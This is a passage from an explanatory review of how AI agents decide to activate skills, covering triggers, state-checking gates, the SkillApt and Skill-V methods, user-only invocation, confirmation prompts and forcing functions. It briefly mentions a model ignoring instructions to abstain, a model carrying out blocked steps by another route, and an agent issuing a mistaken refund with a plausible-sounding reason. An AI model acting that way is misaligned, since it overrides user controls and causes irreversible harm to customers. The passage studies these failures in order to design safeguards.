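In an embedding search, adding an exclusion such as "not for policy questions" to a description may bring it closer to a policy question, because the exclusion contains the words it is supposed to rule out. *SkillAxe* (2026) therefore separates the phrases that describe when to use a skill from those that describe when not to, and measures whether the two groups are far enough apart. *Signals and Queries* argues that similarity to a description cannot represent a near miss. In its tests, better examples improved a rule fitted to tell right requests from wrong ones about three times as much as they improved similarity matching. STRATA instead links opposite procedures and shows the agent the competing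 one.

### Gates that check the state of the system

Some conditions need no interpretation because a program can look them up. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a gate for the customer-care assistant at Wix, a website-building company. Three customers might write, "I want to connect a domain." One already has a domain connected, one has a plan that doesn't include the service, and one doesn't own the site. In each case, the skill for connecting domains would start and then stop at one of its own checks. The gate runs the same checks first and hides any skill that would have to stop.

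In about a month, the assistant received 174,927 messages related to its ten domain skills. The gate blocked 59.4% of the possible pairings of a message with a skill. Ashkenazi and colleagues then replayed 1,000 conversations with all ten skills visible, and in 78 of them (7.8%) the model chose a skill that the gate would have blocked. This rate does not apply to ordinary conversations, because they had picked ones in which the gate had blocked a relevant skill.

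A gate can make activations more likely to be right without any change to the trigger. In the opening example, if a gate removed 60% of the requests that don't need the procedure, spurious activations would fall from 198 to 79, and 55% of activations would be right instead of 32%. This assumes that the trigger is as likely to fire on the requests the gate removes as on the other requests that don't need the procedure.

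The main drawback is maintenance. A developer who changes a skill's checks has to make the same change to the gate, and both have to read current account data. Otherwise the gate may hide a skill that would have worked. This kind of gate also can't detect what a customer wants. It could block a second refund for the same order, but the customer who asks about sale items has a recent order that may well qualify, so "issue a refund" would pass.

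The replay also did not measure the consequences of the choices it recorded. Since the blocked skills would have stopped by themselves, many of the 78 choices might have done no damage beyond wasting the customer's time.

### Learning when to abstain

Guo and colleagues also tested whether past results can show when to load a skill. Their method, SkillApt, uses pairs of runs with and without the skill. Each past task gets a value y, which is 1 if the skill turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it did the reverse, and 0.5 if it made no difference to correctness. For a new task, SkillApt finds up to five similar past tasks and calculates

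score = (0.5 + Σwy) / (1 + Σw)

where w is the similarity of each past task, from 0 to 1. It loads the skill if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the skill helped on one past task with a similarity of 0.4 and made no difference on another with a similarity of 0.2. The score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 1.6 = 0.625, so the skill loads. With no past tasks the score is 0.5, and the agent does without the skill.

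The main test covered 20 skills for logic and medical calculation, with 12 past tasks for each skill and 160 new tasks in total.

| Method | New tasks solved | New tasks on which the skill was loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Never load the skill | 81.9% | 0% |
| Ask the model whether the skill would help | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| SkillApt, with records of success with the skill only | 91.3% | 99.4% |
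| Written conditions drawn from the same past tasks | 85.6% | 33.1% |

The model chose to load the skill almost every time, although its instructions told it to abstain when a skill was unnecessary or likely to distract. Records of success alone were no better at keeping skills from loading. The agent had solved 227 of the 240 past tasks with the skill, but it also solved 204 of those without the skill. The written conditions may have done worse partly because they were limited to 256 words, and most reached that limit.

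Loading the skill spoiled only three answers in this test, so the result mostly shows saved effort. A second test, with 12 other skills and 240 tasks, included 20 tasks on which the skill turned a right answer into a wrong one. SkillApt loaded the skill on 3 of these, while the model, using its own judgement, loaded it on 19. Much of SkillApt's caution came from a lack of records. For medical calculations, it had only one to four past tasks per skill and never loaded any skill, which accounts for at least 10 of the 17 harms it avoided. In a smaller rerun of the first test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, SkillApt loaded the skill on all five tasks where it did harm.

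A developer can't just raise the threshold to 0.99 for dangerous procedures, because the score is not a probability. Five identical past tasks on which the skill always helped would give a score of 5.5/6, or 0.92, so the skill would never load. Collecting the records also requires running each task twice, which is easy for logic problems but would need a realistic simulation for refunds.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses task results to correct the conditions for using a skill. Each skill also has a checklist of what an agent should do when following it. The checklist may be too permissive if a run passes it but the task fails, or too strict if a successful run fails it. A language model proposes a correction, which the system accepts only if it does no worse on past runs. Before each task, a program checks the conditions, and another language model removes skills it is confident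 do not apply.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, agents succeeded 71.9% of the time when an embedding search alone chose the skills, 89.1% with the condition checks added, and 95.3% with the second model added as well. A trained agent without any skills succeeded 78.6% of the time, so poorly matched skills may have been worse than none, although the 71.9% and 78.6% figures may come from different training runs.

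Correcting skills only after failed tasks produced a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 95.3% when skills could also be corrected after successful tasks. This suggests that loosening strict conditions mattered as much as tightening loose ones. But the comparison gives a single figure for each version, with no range, and the agent was learning while its library changed, so even a difference this large may have other causes. The second model judged 29.6% of the retrieved skills inapplicable during training, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate those judgments were.

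### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow trigger misses requests phrased in unfamiliar words, and a broad one activates a procedure for related tasks it wasn't meant to handle. Weber and Taneja's first script guard matched phrases and rejected every reworded question. The language model that replaced it accepted some questions that no script could answer. Agent Skills advises writers to make descriptions somewhat "pushy". That is reasonable for its example, a skill that analyses data files, because loading it unnecessarily does little damage, but it would be poor advice for a procedure that issues refunds.

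The balance is hard to judge because most tests leave out one side of it. Zhou and colleagues measured which skills agents chose, as did Ashkenazi and colleagues, while Ma and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks. None of them measured the harm that spurious activation caused. Guo and colleagues counted spoiled answers, which allows a rough comparison.

In the second test, the skill did harm on 20 tasks and helped on 33, by either correcting the answer or saving effort. SkillApt loaded it on 3 of the harmful tasks and 15 of the useful ones. The model's own judgement was a much broader trigger, loading it on 19 of the harmful tasks and 31 of the useful ones. The table gives the total penalty for each approach if every missed use counts as 1.

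| Cost of each harmful use | Never load | SkillApt | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 | 59 |
| 99 | 33 | 315 | 1,883 |

Replacing SkillApt with the broader trigger adds 16 useful loads and 16 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed use is worse than a harmful one. SkillApt is the best choice when a harmful use is between one and five times as bad as a missed one. Above five times, never loading the skill is better. These totals come from one model and short problems, and they don't account for the extra text the model has to read. Still, a trigger that works well for giving advice may be far too unreliable to start an irreversible action.

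### Leaving the decision to the user

If even a good trigger isn't reliable enough, a designer can let only the user start the procedure. Claude Code has a setting for this. If the model tries to run such a skill anyway, according to Anthropic, the software blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Since version 2.1.196, the setting also stops scheduled tasks from starting the skill. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Codex CLI Skills Ecosystem* that a developer using Codex can turn off automatic use of a skill so that it starts only when a user names it.

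A skill can lose the protection when it moves to another product. Claude Code's setting is not part of the open standard for skills, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it. An author who deletes the setting to clear the error also removes the protection.

With this kind of control, users have to remember that the skill exists and recognise when it applies. The underlying tools also need limits, because a model may be able to take the same steps without the skill. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox, which usually restricts the agent to the current workspace and blocks network access by default, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask.

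A confirmation question is a compromise between acting and doing nothing. If the 30 seconds lost through a missed refund count as a loss of 1, a mistaken refund is a loss of 40, and asking, assumed to take six seconds, is a loss of 0.2. For a message with a 97.7% chance of being a refund request, the expected loss is 0.91 from issuing the refund, 0.98 from not issuing it, and only 0.2 from asking if the answer is reliable. On these figures, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a refund request is between 20% and 99.5%.

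But people do not always read what they approve. If half of the mistaken refunds got through the confirmation step, asking would cost 0.66 for the same message. That is still less than the cost of issuing the refund without asking, but asking loses much of its benefit.

### Forcing functions and distinct controls

Hospitals have tested how much a confirmation step reduces human error. Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders*, divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups. One group had to acknowledge an alert showing the patient's identity before placing an order, another had to re-enter identifying details, and the third did neither. The researchers counted orders that a clinician quickly withdrew and placed again for a different patient. The alert reduced the odds of such an order by 16%, and re-entry by 40%.

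Re-entering the details is a forcing function, a design that stops people from continuing until they have done a step they would normally leave out when they make a slip. It works better than an alert because people can't get past it with a habitual click. The trial probably missed some errors, since it counted only those that clinicians noticed and corrected.

A stricter barrier can also cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Prescribers gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. An agent that needs a supervisor's approval to issue a refund could likewise leave a customer waiting for money the shop clearly owes.

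Designers can also make controls harder to confuse, usually by giving them different shapes and positions. Fitts and Jones found in 1947 that about half of 460 errors with aircraft controls involved operating one control in place of another. These error reports identify the problem but do not measure how well the remedy works.

*SkillSeam* provides a more direct test for agents. An agent with one skill for recording expenses and one unrelated skill chose the expense skill for all 32 requests. When a second expense skill with synonymous wording replaced the unrelated one, the agent chose this duplicate for 15 of the requests. The requests formed 16 pairs of paraphrases, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase", and in half of the pairs the two requests led to different skills. Removing the duplicate would solve this problem without narrowing or broadening either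 description.

For the shop, a forcing function could be a refund tool that works only after the customer presses a button showing the order number and amount. The customer who asked about sale items would then have to confirm the refund separately before any money moved. A form that the agent fills in would be weaker, because an agent that has misread the question can also write a plausible reason for the refund.
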